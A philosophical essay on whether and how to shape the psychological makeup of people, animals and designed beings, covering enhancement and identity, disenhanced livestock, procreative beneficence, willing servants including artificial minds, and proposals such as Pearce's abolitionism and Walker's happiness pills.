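Suppose a treatment has ten stages, each of which replaces a different tenth of a person's original memories, desires and attachments. Each stage preserves nine-tenths of what was there before it, but none of the originals remain after the last. The person survives the treatment if survival requires only that each period of her life overlap enough with the next, but not if it requires some direct connection with her earlier self, such as a memory or a plan.

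Walter Glannon takes the second view and argues that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable because such connections could not last that long. Bostrom replies that people can have projects that take centuries, and that old people often remember their youth quite well. He adds that if Glannon were right, it would be undesirable for small children to grow up, since adults don't remember being small children and small children don't make plans for their adult lives.

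Bostrom thinks growing up creates a dilemma for anyone who objects to radical enhancement on grounds of identity. If our standard for survival is generous enough for a baby to survive becoming an adult, an adult could also survive becoming posthuman. If our standard is stricter, babies don't survive growing up, but we don't think growing up is bad for them. Either way, identity gives us no general reason to avoid becoming posthuman.

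The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first. A baby has no marriage or life's work to lose, so a break that doesn't harm a baby could still harm an adult. Agar similarly thinks that growing up is a little sad but worthwhile, because adults can form mature interests and settled plans. Someone who kept enhancing herself forever might never settle on anything. Davies compares her to a walker on an infinite beach that gets slightly better the further she goes. She could walk forever without enjoying any of it, but she could also decide that one spot was good enough and sit down.

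Even if gradual change helps a person survive, it doesn't always protect what she values. Davies imagines a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. They gradually drift apart over the years, until they stay together only to reassure voters, and they look back on their early love as naive. Neither regrets how things turned out, but if they had foreseen it at the start, they would have had a strong reason to prevent it.

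Bostrom lists conditions under which a person would be most likely to keep her identity while becoming posthuman. She adds to her capacities without losing the old ones, which she still uses from time to time. She changes slowly and freely chooses each step. She keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and many of her relationships, and the change fits her idea of her own life. Under these conditions, much of what Cohen would want her to preserve would also survive. Bostrom doesn't think she has to meet all of them, since we don't ask as much of people who emigrate or change religion.

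The solitary animal can't meet all of these conditions, because it can't freely choose each step or fit the change into an idea of its own life. But the keeper could still make small changes that leave its memories and attachments intact. The animal that came to enjoy company would then probably be the same one that took the drug.

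## How should a makeup be chosen for a being that does not yet exist?

Instead of drugging the animals, the keeper could breed only from those that tolerate company best. After enough generations, the animals in the enclosure would enjoy living together. None of them would have given up a solitary life, so the keeper would have no old tastes or attachments to protect.

Creating a being with a certain makeup differs from altering an existing one in two ways. First, there is no earlier makeup to guide the choice. Voorhoeve's artist could judge the banker's life by the preferences he already had, but an animal that doesn't yet exist has no preferences. Second, the choice usually makes nobody worse off. If the keeper had paired different parents, a different animal would have been born, rather than the same animal with a different temperament.

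Derek Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. Suppose a woman knows that a child she conceives this month will have a painful illness, but that one she conceives in three months will be healthy. She doesn't wait, and her child has a painful life that is still worth living. Most people think she should have waited. But she hasn't made her child worse off, because if she had waited, that child would never have existed.

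Sometimes only one of these differences is present. An engineer who edits an embryo's genes may be changing the makeup of an animal that would have existed anyway. The embryo has no standards of its own, but the animal that grows from it may be worse off than it would have been without the edit. So whether an animal has lost anything may depend on whether the engineer acted before or after conception, even if the resulting animals would be exactly alike.

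### Blind hens in crowded sheds

Hens in large flocks often peck out one another's feathers, and some kill and eat other hens. In 1985 Ali and Cheng studied a line of hens blind from a natural mutation. The blind hens had less damage to their feathers and combs than sighted hens, laid more eggs and ate less. The philosopher Paul Thompson uses this case to pose a conundrum. If all that matters is how the animals fare, breeding blind hens seems an improvement, but most people think it would be wrong.

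Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Blind Hens' Challenge* that blind hens probably don't fare better than sighted hens. Some of their evidence comes from *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, in which Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011) compared 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. The blind chicks weighed less, pecked at their surroundings less and were less likely to stay close together. They also walked in circles and pecked at the air. In a later experiment, nearly 30% of the blind chicks died, compared with 4% of the sighted ones.

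Collins and colleagues also found that the blind chicks seemed less stressed when they were alone. Sandøe and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that blind hens need company as much as other hens do but can't take part in the life of the flock. If they are right, blindness affects what the hens can get without changing what is good for them. The other possible explanation is that blind hens have a different makeup and need less company.

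The later studies don't fully settle the matter. Collins and colleagues kept their chicks in groups of six, whereas many of Ali and Cheng's sighted hens probably suffered badly from pecking. A blind hen might still be better off than a sighted one if the flock is violent enough, though Sandøe and colleagues doubt that this would make up for the other problems.

### What if the blind hens were happier?

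Even if blind hens don't fare better, some other change to farm animals might make them happier, and many people would still object. The animal welfare scientist John Webster thinks we should respect an animal's telos, or essential nature, which he calls "the pigness of a pig". Sandøe and colleagues reply that breeding hens to be blind gives them a different nature rather than frustrating the one they have. Bernard Rollin, who also appeals to telos, sees nothing wrong with changing an animal's nature if this makes the animal happier and harms nobody else.

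A perfectionist could argue that a blind hen fares badly because she can't do what hens naturally do, even if she never misses it. This objection depends on measuring her welfare against the nature of her species. If her individual nature matters instead, she may be flourishing.

Defenders of animal rights can object to a farmer who blinds a sighted hen even if she loses no welfare, because her rights can still be violated. According to Sandøe and colleagues, they have no similar objection to breeding a blind hen, because before conception there is no hen to wrong. This explanation is incomplete, since someone who buries a time bomb that kills a child born years later has violated the child's rights. The difference is that the child could have lived without the bomb, but this particular hen could not have existed with sight.

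Other critics argue that the wrong lies with the people involved. *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* (2018) appeals to the value of a meaningful relationship between farmers and their animals, and to ecofeminist criticism of a "logic of domination". Adam Henschke objects that companies would alter animals to make more money while avoiding criticism. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* answers that a scientist working for such a company might still want to reduce suffering. Even if the company's motives were bad, the hens it produced could be happier.

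### Livestock that don't suffer from pain

Shriver (2009) makes a more radical proposal in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*. He distinguishes the sensory side of pain, such as where it is and whether it burns or stabs, from its unpleasantness. Some people with damage to a brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex say they still feel pain but no longer mind it. Researchers have also bred mice without P311, a peptide found in this region. The mice reacted normally to heat and pressure but, unlike normal mice, didn't learn to avoid a place where they had received painful injections. Shriver thinks engineers may soon be able to make similar changes to pigs and cattle.

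Shriver would prefer people to stop eating meat from factory farms, but he doesn't expect enough of them to do so. If farmers are going to keep animals in these conditions anyway, he argues, they should keep animals that suffer less. He thinks defenders of animal rights have reason to agree, because violating an animal's rights and making it suffer is worse than only violating its rights. However, in a survey described by the blog Practical Ethics, vegetarians and members of the animal protection community strongly opposed developing pain-free animals for laboratories.

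Some objections concern the animals' welfare. An animal that doesn't mind pain may not learn to avoid injuries, and farmers may treat it more carelessly. If engineers remove only the unpleasantness of pain, the animal might still suffer from fear and anxiety. Shriver takes these risks seriously and accepts Rollin's rule that engineered animals should be no worse off than their parent stock.

In *For their own good?*, Monsó and Hintze object that even complete success would prevent animals from having a good life. They imagine Wilbur, a pig altered as an embryo so that he never has an unpleasant feeling. They assume Wilbur would have existed without the alteration, which allows them to say that he has lost something.

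Monsó and Hintze argue that Wilbur may even have lost some pleasures. People enjoy being absorbed in a task that is neither too easy nor too hard, and Monsó and Hintze suspect that this requires the ability to feel bored or anxious. Wilbur would also lack other goods. He could not grieve for a friend or make up after a quarrel, and he might not help a pig in trouble. In one experiment, rats given an anti-anxiety drug were much less likely to free a trapped rat, though they would still open a container to get chocolate. Wilbur also could not protest against how people treated him.

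Monsó and Hintze say that all of Wilbur's companions would be interchangeable to him, but he could still enjoy one pig's company much more than another's. The experiment with rats better supports the claim that he would care less about others. For a hedonist, though, caring less would make Wilbur worse off only if it led to less pleasure, since he can't feel pain.

### Fitting the animal to the shed

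Monsó and Hintze agree with Shriver that altered animals would be better off than the animals now on factory farms. They disagree with him mainly about which alternative to compare the altered animals with. Suppose an ordinary pig has a welfare level of −40 in a factory shed and 60 on a good farm, while an altered pig has 5 in the shed and 30 on the farm. Neither makeup is better in both settings, because the altered pig does better only in the shed.

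But farmers choose the setting as well as the pig. Suppose altered pigs would always stay in the shed, whereas ordinary pigs had a chance p of moving to a good farm because people objected to their suffering. The expected welfare of an ordinary pig would be:

−40(1 − p) + 60p = 100p − 40

This is greater than 5 if p is greater than 0.45. The altered pigs are the better choice if reform is unlikely, but if it is likely, breeding them could leave future pigs with worse lives than they might have had.

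Sandøe and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing blind hens, that a change can improve on present practice and still be the wrong choice if it prevents a greater improvement later. In *Genome Editing for Farm Animal Welfare in a Non-Ideal World*, Hiekel and Ach (2025) warn that edits that help animals would probably also prolong factory farming. They would still tolerate some of these edits, provided that people also did what they could to remove the obstacles to giving animals' interests equal weight. An ethics report covered by the campaign group Surge recommends stricter standards, under which breeders would not enhance traits "merely so that they may better endure conditions of poor welfare".

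This objection is that breeding altered pigs may leave pigs in general with worse lives. It concerns welfare, but it doesn't imply that an altered pig in the shed fares worse than an ordinary pig there.

### Choosing the child with the best life

Parents who use genetic tests to choose between embryos face a similar question. Julian Savulescu argues for a principle he calls procreative beneficence. In *Understanding procreative beneficence*, he and Kahane say that people should select, from the children they could have, the one whose life can be expected to go best, or one whose life should be "at least as good" as any other's. They compare this to telling parents to give their child the best education, and don't regard it as an absolute obligation. In *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, they describe it as a significant moral reason to choose the child expected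 to enjoy the most well-being.

The comparison with education is imperfect, because a good school benefits a child who already exists. Parents who choose one embryo over another don't make either child better off, so their reason to choose the child with the better life must be impersonal. Savulescu and Kahane think the two best objections to their principle are that it relies on impersonal reasons and that it requires a conception of well-being.

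To apply the principle to temperament, parents need to know which makeups tend to bring better lives. They have fairly good evidence that calm people feel better than anxious ones, but much weaker evidence about how open people compare with conventional ones. A condition that is a mere difference gives them no reason to choose for or against it. If there is no fact about whether a placid life is better than a keen one, parents can't use the principle to choose between a placid child and a keen one.

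The principle also needs rewording for cases in which neither life is better and the two are not exactly equal. Neither child then has a life "at least as good" as the other's, so parents could not satisfy the principle by choosing either. They could instead follow Sen's rule, which requires only a partial ranking, and choose any child whose life is not expected to be worse than another's.

Another reply to the objection about well-being is that some traits are useful whatever sort of life a child leads. *Procreative Beneficence*, a University of Oxford notice for a talk, gives memory and empathy as examples of such "all-purpose means". A good memory, for example, would help both a surgeon and a gardener. But a trait can help people carry out their plans without making their lives better overall, since an empathetic child may also suffer more when others do. All-purpose means also don't help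 parents decide whether it is better to be a person with great ambitions or one who is happy with very few.

The principle can also support troubling choices when a child's prospects depend on other people's prejudices. If employers discriminated against shy people, parents would have a reason to select an outgoing child, much as a farmer might select a hen that tolerates a crowded shed. Savulescu and Kahane accept that other considerations, including distributive justice, can compete with procreative beneficence. Parents might therefore have a reason to choose the outgoing child but also a reason not to help normalize the prejudice.

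### Fehige's red tree

The principle of procreative beneficence may seem to favour a child with modest desires, since she could easily get what she wanted. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), Christoph Fehige denies that there is anything good about creating a desire and then satisfying it. He imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give a woman called Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. We have given her a satisfied desire, but we don't seem to have done her any good.

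On Fehige's view, it matters that people don't have frustrated desires, but not that they have satisfied ones. Let S be the total strength of a being's satisfied desires and F the total strength of its frustrated ones. A simple desire theory and Fehige's view then give different measures of its welfare:

Simple desire theory: W = S − F

Fehige's view: W = −F

Suppose we could create an ambitious being with 100 units of satisfied desire and 10 of frustrated desire, or a contented one with 20 of satisfied desire and none of frustrated desire. The ambitious being scores higher on the simple theory, which subtracts frustrated desire from satisfied desire, by 90 to 20. Fehige's view counts only frustrated desire, so the contented being comes out ahead by 0 to −10.

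On Fehige's view, then, any being we create should be contented, but we have no reason to create contented beings for their own sake. This explains what seems wrong with the preference adjustment machine, which gives people desires that the world already satisfies. But the view also implies that a long and happy life with one disappointment is worse than a life without any desires, which is very hard to accept.

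As with Parfit's addictive drug, the example may be convincing partly because Kate seems to feel nothing when she gets what she wants. A hedonist can agree with Fehige about desires and still think it is good to create pleasure. Sandøe and colleagues point out a related difference in farm animals. If breeders remove a desire whose satisfaction would have given an animal pleasure, a hedonist counts the missing pleasure as a loss, but on a preference view there seems to be no loss because the animal has no frustrated desire.

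### Beings that want to serve

In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) and *Designing People to Serve* (2012), Steve Petersen defends designing people who would love to serve, for example by doing other people's laundry. He argues that, unlike slaves, who have to work against their will, these servants would be doing what they most wanted to do. They would not have chosen their desires, but humans don't choose their basic desires either. And their designer would not have taken a better life away from them, since they would not have existed with other passions.

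Some objections to Petersen's proposal are about the servant's welfare. A life of laundry might lack knowledge, friendship and achievement, which would make it a poor life on most objective-list theories. Petersen can reply that laundry seems dull to us because of our makeup, and that the servant might find it fascinating. This answers the worry that she would be bored, but not the worry that she would lack other goods. Showing that her life is worth living would not be enough either, because the designer might have been able to create someone with a much better life.

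The welfare of a servant whose only passion is doing laundry would also depend heavily on her circumstances. If people invented clothes that never needed washing, she might have nothing left to enjoy. By Fehige's standard, she would be no worse off than a being without desires while there was laundry to do, but much worse off once there was none. A designer who cared about her welfare could give her several interests or make it easy for her to acquire new ones.

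Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza raise a different objection in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They imagine a conscious space probe that deserves as much moral consideration as a human, but whose designers have made it want to fly into the Sun and die there for science. They think the designers would have wronged the probe by making it value its own life too little, even if it were delighted with its mission. They argue that designers should give any artificial mind with this moral status an appropriate sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values.

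Petersen could reply that a human explorer who risks her life for science may still respect herself. But the explorer can usually ask whether the risk is worth it and change her mind. If the probe can't do this, or if it thinks its life matters less than a human's, the objection still applies, however enthusiastic the probe is. The objection is weaker against the laundry lover, because someone can enjoy washing clothes and still know that her interests count as much as anyone's.

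In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing artificial beings with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. This could be wrong even if they were as happy as any being could be. Designing such servants differs from parenting and natural selection, which also shape what people want. Good parents don't form a child's whole character for their own convenience, and natural selection is not an agent with plans for us. Someone might object that before the servant exists, there is nobody whose autonomy the designer could violate. Bales's conclusion may survive this objection if the wrong lies in how the designer's plan continues to control the servant's will after she exists.

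Designers can already write goals into some artificial systems. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a software agent whose written description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then invited its simulated neighbours. The paper argues that such agents may have desires and welfare, but researchers don't yet know how to measure either reliably. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) found that some language models' stated preferences matched their choices, but their answers to a well-being questionnaire changed when the prompts were reworded. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) argues that current tests don't adequately distinguish pleasant and unpleasant states from role-play.

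If designers do create beings with welfare, they could avoid some of these objections by making servants who enjoy laundry, understand their own worth and can develop other interests. They would also have to let the servants act on those interests, and some would probably give up laundry.

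## Which states of mind should be cultivated, and on what grounds?

A designer who gives a servant interests besides laundry still has to decide how the servant will usually feel. People who start meditation or antidepressants make a similar choice for themselves. Philosophers have recommended several states of mind, including bliss, freedom from craving, insight and good character. We can ask whether each would be good for any mind or only for minds like ours.

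### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to end suffering in all creatures. HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), the text of his talks on the subject, compares three methods. Electrodes in the brain's reward centres give pleasure that doesn't fade, but the pleasure is the same whatever happens, so users stop responding to the world and don't want to raise children. Better drugs might avoid this, but people would have to take them from birth. Pearce prefers to edit genes so that people are born with a much higher hedonic set point. His models are hyperthymic people, who are nearly always very happy but still energetic and alert to their surroundings.

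People with a raised set point would still have better and worse days. In an interview with Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce pictures present experience as running from −10 to +10 and future experience from +70 to +100. The worst future feeling would be far better than the best present one, but a drop from +100 to +70 could still signal danger.

Pearce defends this programme in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he published on HedWeb. He argues that people already spend much of their time trying to feel better, and that genetic change would achieve this more efficiently. This argument might persuade someone who mainly wants to be happy, but it would not persuade Arneson, because he wanted to keep his marriage.

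Pearce's other argument doesn't depend on what anyone wants. He thinks value is a felt quality of experience, like redness. Redness exists only in minds, but minds are part of the world, so it is an objective fact that someone is having a red experience. He thinks the badness of agony is an objective fact in the same way. If he is right, agony is bad in any being, whatever its psychological makeup.

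Even if Pearce is right about agony, this doesn't show that we should aim for bliss. As a negative utilitarian, he thinks morality requires us to reduce suffering but not to make happy beings happier. He tells Raal that he would press an off-switch for all suffering if there were one, though in practice he wants the law to protect life. If only suffering mattered, a painless end to all life would be as good as a world of bliss. To prefer the world of bliss, we also have to think that pleasure is good, as most hedonists do.

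In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (Pearce and Bastian, 2020), the psychologist Brock Bastian objects to abolishing suffering because pain and fear serve as alarms. He grants that a fall in pleasure might make someone less keen on a reward, but doubts that it would make them run from a lion. He also thinks people need some unpleasant experiences, as a contrast, to enjoy pleasant ones. Pearce replies that people who have been depressed all their lives suffer horribly without having known happiness, so misery doesn't require a contrast, and it is unclear why happiness would.

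Pain's role as an alarm is a harder problem. Suppose a woman touches a hot stove and her feelings drop from +100 to +70. If she snatches her hand away as fast as anyone would, and can think only of making the feeling stop, we may doubt that the feeling is still pleasant. If Street is right that this kind of reaction is part of what makes a sensation pain, her feeling might be pain. Pearce has to assume that a feeling can stay pleasant even when it makes us react as we would to pain.

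### Can mood improve while values stay the same?

Pearce would like to change many human preferences, such as the desire for status, but he thinks the hedonic set point could be raised without doing so. Someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven could keep that preference and enjoy both composers more. If Pearce is right, raising the set point avoids the problem of Voorhoeve's artist, because people could judge the change by the same values before and after.

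In principle, all of someone's feelings could be made more pleasant without changing her preferences, at least those between experiences. Suppose an experience that used to feel like x now feels like 85 + 1.5x, so that −10 becomes 70 and +10 becomes 100. If Mozart used to give her 6 and Beethoven 4, they now give her 94 and 91, and she still prefers Mozart. But her preferences between feeling something and feeling nothing may change. She would once have wanted to be unconscious for an operation that felt like −8. The same operation would now feel like 73, and if she cared only about her feelings, she would rather stay awake.

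Some evidence comes from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., who had suffered from the disorder for 46 years. After surgery his anxiety score fell from 18 to 4 and his depression score from 14 to 2. About six months later he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and for years afterwards he listened to almost nothing but Johnny Cash. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to the Rolling Stones and his other old favourites. The stimulation may have changed his taste directly, or he may have liked Cash because the songs suited his new confidence.

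Mr B. is unusual. Most of the patients interviewed for *Becoming more oneself?*, who were treated for the same disorder, regained interest in things without acquiring different interests. Some said they held the same opinions but now dared to voice them. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* likewise reports that stimulation did not significantly alter patients' values, judging by the activities they preferred. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, researchers asked 49 people with Parkinson's disease which of their characteristics they most feared losing. Patients and their care partners rated these characteristics as stronger after the treatment.

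So people can feel much better and still value most of what they valued before. But these patients were ill, and treatment may have restored feelings and interests that their illness had suppressed. We can't infer from this that someone's values would survive a level of happiness that no human has reached.

### Walker's happiness pills

In *Happy-people-pills for all*, Mark Walker (2011) makes the more modest proposal of making ordinary people about as happy as the happiest 5% or 10% are now. Researchers would first test existing antidepressants on healthy people, then try to develop a pill that copies the brain chemistry of hyperthymic people, who are unusually cheerful by temperament. Walker describes a woman who had lost her husband and her job within a year. She was sad but still cheerful, and saw a psychiatrist only to get advice about her grieving son.

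Walker denies that the pills require a choice between happiness and other goods. They may seem to if we think of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which people who take a drug called soma are happy but have no deep friendships and achieve nothing serious. Walker cites a review of 225 papers by Sonja Lyubomirsky, Laura King and Ed Diener, which found that happier people do better in their work, relationships and health. Some of the studies followed people over time or raised their mood in a laboratory, and these suggest that happiness is partly the cause. If so, hedonists should want the pills for the happiness, perfectionists for the achievement, and pluralists for both.

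Even if every major theory of welfare supports the pills for humans, the pills might not benefit beings with other psychological makeups, since all the evidence comes from humans. The benefits to humans may also be smaller than they look. The average correlation between happiness and success at work was 0.27, which means someone happier than most people has about a 59% chance of above-average success. Some of this advantage might disappear if everyone took the pills. If employers tend to hire the most cheerful applicant, making all applicants more cheerful won't create more jobs.

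Existing drugs may not work as Walker hopes. He found encouraging signs in a review of 135 studies of antidepressants in healthy volunteers, but only one lasted six weeks. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, a trial of 66 people, found that volunteers taking escitalopram, a common antidepressant, were guided less by past rewards and punishments. *SSRIs*, a review that describes this trial, suggests that the drug may relieve emotional pain partly by making people less sensitive to rewards. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, a trial of 64 volunteers, found that the drug reduced learning from punishment. These were laboratory tasks, and the volunteers may have managed well in daily life. But Pearce and Walker both want people to stay responsive to events, and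 this drug seems to make them less responsive.

Walker also answers an objection from the US President's Council on Bioethics that "an untroubled soul in a troubling world is a shrunken human being". He replies that hyperthymic people do have bad feelings when something bad happens. The widow grieved for her husband, but her grief didn't overwhelm her.

### Aristotle on enjoying the right things

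The Council's objection goes back at least to Aristotle, who writes in Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a good upbringing teaches people to feel pleasure and pain at the right things. On his view, someone who became cheerful about a friend's death would have become a worse person, however pleasant the change. He also thinks people acquire good character by practice, becoming just by doing just acts, as builders learn to build by building.

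Aristotle's case for cultivating character rests on the principle that a thing of any kind does well by doing its characteristic work well. A good horse, for example, runs well and carries its rider steadily. But the characteristic work of humans is to live by reason, so the virtues he recommends, such as generosity with money, are specific to humans.

This is useful advice for someone whose nature is fixed, but much less useful for someone who can choose a nature. As with fitting desires, an engineer could make a creature that perfectly performed its characteristic work of eating and sleeping. Aristotle could place its life below ours only by relying on his ranking of kinds, not on the principle that each kind should do its own work well.

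### Stoic and Buddhist training

The Stoics recommend changing what we want. The Stoic Epictetus, a former slave, begins his *Handbook* by distinguishing what is up to us, such as our judgements and desires, from what is not, such as our health, property and reputation. Nobody can frustrate a person who wants only what is up to him. Epictetus advises his readers to work towards this state by practising on small things. Someone who is fond of a jug should remind himself that it is a jug, so that he won't be upset when it breaks. In the same way, he should remind himself that his wife and child are mortal, so that he won't be upset when they die.

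Zinke's preference adjustment machine makes people want whatever is already the case. The Stoics also recommend changing desires, but they have a reason that the machine's designer lacks. They think virtue is the only real good, so anyone who is devastated by a loss is mistaken about the value of what they lost. The strongest objection is that virtue is not the only real good. If a child's life really is good, a parent who loses a child and feels no grief has failed to recognize how much they have lost.

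The Stoic goal applies to every rational mind, whether or not it craves anything. In the last of his surviving *Letters to Lucilius*, Seneca argues that the good belongs only to beings with reason, which for him means gods and humans. Infants don't have reason yet and animals never will, so Seneca has to say that nothing is truly good or bad for a pig, even one in agony, which is very hard to believe.

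Buddhists take the suffering of animals more seriously. In his first sermon, as the early texts record it, the Buddha teaches that craving causes suffering, that suffering ends when craving does, and that the way to end it is a path of ethical conduct, meditation and wisdom. Another early discourse compares bodily pain to an arrow. An untrained person in pain also grieves about it, as if struck by a second arrow, while a trained person feels only the first. The training removes the distress about pain but not the pain itself, whereas Pearce wants to remove both.

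The Buddhist path is meant to end craving, so it could not help a being that had never craved anything. However, Buddhist texts treat humans, animals and most gods as subject to craving, so this excludes very few beings. The texts present the end of suffering as good for everyone, and the *Metta Sutta*, a discourse on loving-kindness, expresses the wish that all living things be happy. In *Consequences of Compassion* (2009), the philosopher Charles Goodman interprets Buddhist ethics as aiming at the welfare of all sentient beings.

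It is less clear that the trained state is a happy one in Walker's sense. Owen Flanagan, in *The Bodhisattva's Brain* (2011), distinguishes the cheerful moods that psychologists measure from the serenity that Buddhists seek, which is supposed to come from wisdom and virtue. We can't learn from studies of positive mood whether Buddhists have achieved this serenity. A pill that produced calm without wisdom would not give them that serenity.

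Pearce thinks Buddhists should welcome biotechnology if it works. In his view, we can end suffering and keep our desires, and a society without desires might stagnate. Pearce (2015), in *Buddhism vs. Utilitarianism*, accepts that most Buddhists would doubt this, and that technology doesn't seem to have made people happier so far. Buddhists can reply that craving is only one kind of wanting, and that someone free of craving can still want to help a sick neighbour. It is harder to say whether such a person can love someone in particular as most people do, since losing that person is supposed to leave them undisturbed.

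### Metzinger's three conditions

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks ethics should ask what a good state of consciousness is, as well as what a good action is. In a passage posted online as *What is a good state of consciousness?* (2012), he suggests three conditions. A desirable state should minimise suffering in all beings that can suffer. Ideally, it should bring insight. And it should lead to behaviour that makes further valuable experiences more likely.

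These conditions rule out constant bliss from an electrode, because people learn nothing from it and it leaves them unable to respond to the world. The first condition covers beings of every makeup, but the second favours minds that can understand things. A pig asleep in the sun isn't learning anything, though its state seems good for it. We can't use the third condition to work out which experiences are valuable, because we would already need to know that to apply it.

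The conditions can also conflict. A woman who discovers that her husband has lied to her for years gains insight but also suffers. To decide whether her state is better than contented ignorance, we would need to know how to weigh the insight against the suffering. Metzinger offers the conditions as an intuition, not a worked-out theory, and doesn't give them weights.

Metzinger (2017), in *Suffering*, asks you to imagine choosing, by your own criteria, which moments of your life you will relive for eternity. You may find that you value fewer of your experiences than you thought. But a keen person might choose a storm at sea and a placid person an afternoon in the garden, and the exercise gives us no way to judge who has chosen better.

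Metzinger would cultivate people's mental states through their culture. The abstract of his book *The elephant and the blind* (2024) describes a culture that does this "in an ethical and evidence-based way". The book is about experiences of "pure consciousness", which Metzinger takes to have no positive perceptual content. Schöllhorn-Gaar (2026), in *Pure Consciousness and Bewusstseinskultur*, argues that this lack of content is a lasting problem for a culture based on such experiences, and it is indeed hard to say what someone learns from them.

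### What is left when pleasure is free?

Most of these proposals assume that good states are hard to reach, but Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a future in which they are easy to reach. In his scenario, the development of superintelligent AI has gone well, machines do every useful job better than people can, and people can reshape their own minds at will. Bostrom asks what else is worth having when anyone can have as much pleasure as they like.

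According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom thinks that lives in a world where nobody's efforts are needed could still be full of intense beauty and deep appreciation of art. AI could also set people challenges, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. Some philosophers think a meaningful life has to produce something of value, but Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough.

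Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes some of his humbler examples. People might run out of profound truths to discover, but they can always enjoy another cup of tea. They can climb Everest on foot even though a machine could put them on the summit, just as people climb mountains today when they could hire a helicopter. And if someone's grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, no machine could do the remembering for them.

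According to the review, sport would probably not survive, because few people would watch a weightlifting contest if a computer could predict from each contestant's genes and training exactly how much they would lift. Voorhoeve's list of widely recognised goods would also shrink, since wealth and job satisfaction would matter much less, though family and friends would remain on it.

A machine could make the grandson feel that he had honoured his grandmother's wish, but the feeling would be false unless he had actually done so. Friendship and knowledge also depend on more than how a person feels, so being able to produce pleasure at will doesn't provide these goods. But people in Bostrom's world could also stop wanting them. If the grandson deleted his wish to remember his grandmother and felt wonderful, hedonists and list theorists would disagree about whether he had lost anything, as they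 do about Arneson's pill. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never explains how to weigh such losses against the pleasure. Without a way to weigh them, we can't tell whether the grandson is better off.

### Autonomy

Even if one of these proposals is correct, and some state of mind is better than others for every being, we might still object to putting everyone into it.

Walker thinks secretly adding a happiness pill to a contented person's food would give her an artificial happiness that was not authentically hers. If she chose the pill because she wanted to be more cheerful, her happiness would be artificial but authentic. He also imagines Suzie, whose great happiness is natural but not authentic because she wishes she had the dark moods of her favourite painter.

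*Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) distinguishes the authenticity of a person's traits from that of her values. The distinction helps when a treatment changes only her traits, because we can ask whether the new ones fit what she cares about. If the treatment changes her values too, her approval afterwards doesn't show that she would have agreed beforehand.

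The objection from autonomy applies to imposing a state of mind, not to ranking it. A person can be right to resent an imposed treatment even if it makes her better off. Autonomy could affect the ranking if choosing one's own character is itself a benefit, because a chosen temperament might then be better to have than the same temperament imposed. But we could allow for this by counting autonomy among the goods used to rank lives.

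The objection is weaker for beings that can't consent. Pearce hopes to reduce suffering in nature with gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. A mouse can't agree to such a change or refuse it, so anyone who opposes giving mice a happier makeup needs a different reason, such as the danger that mice without fear would soon be eaten.

### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that people should be free to try "experiments of living". People differ in what pleases and hurts them, so a way of life that helps one person flourish may harm another. They are also fallible, and can find out which ways of life are worthwhile only if somebody tries them.

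Mill assumes that some ways of life are better than others, since otherwise experiments in living could not show which are better. He argues against enforcing a ranking, and against being too sure of the one we have. If a government gave every child the temperament that now seems best, soon nobody would be left whose life could show that the choice was wrong. Pearce replies to the worry about uniformity that happier people tend to explore more, so they are less likely to get stuck. But a uniformly cheerful population could explore more and still miss things that only a melancholy person would notice.

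A psychological makeup can be better for each person who has it without being the best one for everybody to have, so diversity can matter even if the ranking is correct. Suppose an anxious villager gets up every night to check the dam, and a pill would make her calm. She would be better off taking it, and if she alone did, someone else might take over the checks. But if everyone who would worry about the dam took the pill, the village might flood.

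### Political misuse

Governments have used rankings of people to justify terrible acts. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had classed as "feeble-minded". Historians later found good evidence that her intelligence was normal. The officials would have had no right to sterilise her even if they had judged her intelligence correctly.

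A ranking by welfare does not support this kind of treatment. If a person's life is worse because of her makeup, others have more reason to help her, and she matters as much as anyone else. The main objection is therefore to what officials do with a ranking. Cases like Buck's also give us reason to doubt the rankings themselves, because officials who want to control a group have a motive to believe that its members live badly. A ranking is especially suspect if nobody has asked the people ranked lowest how their lives are going.

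According to the journalist Marlene Halser, Metzinger thinks society should not decide for everyone which states of consciousness are desirable, because people have different criteria for a good life. Governments could still act on a ranking without imposing it. Walker asks them to fund research into happiness pills. He estimates that the research would cost at most ten billion dollars over ten years, and adults could then decide whether to take the pills. They would be less free to refuse the pills if employers would not hire people who did.
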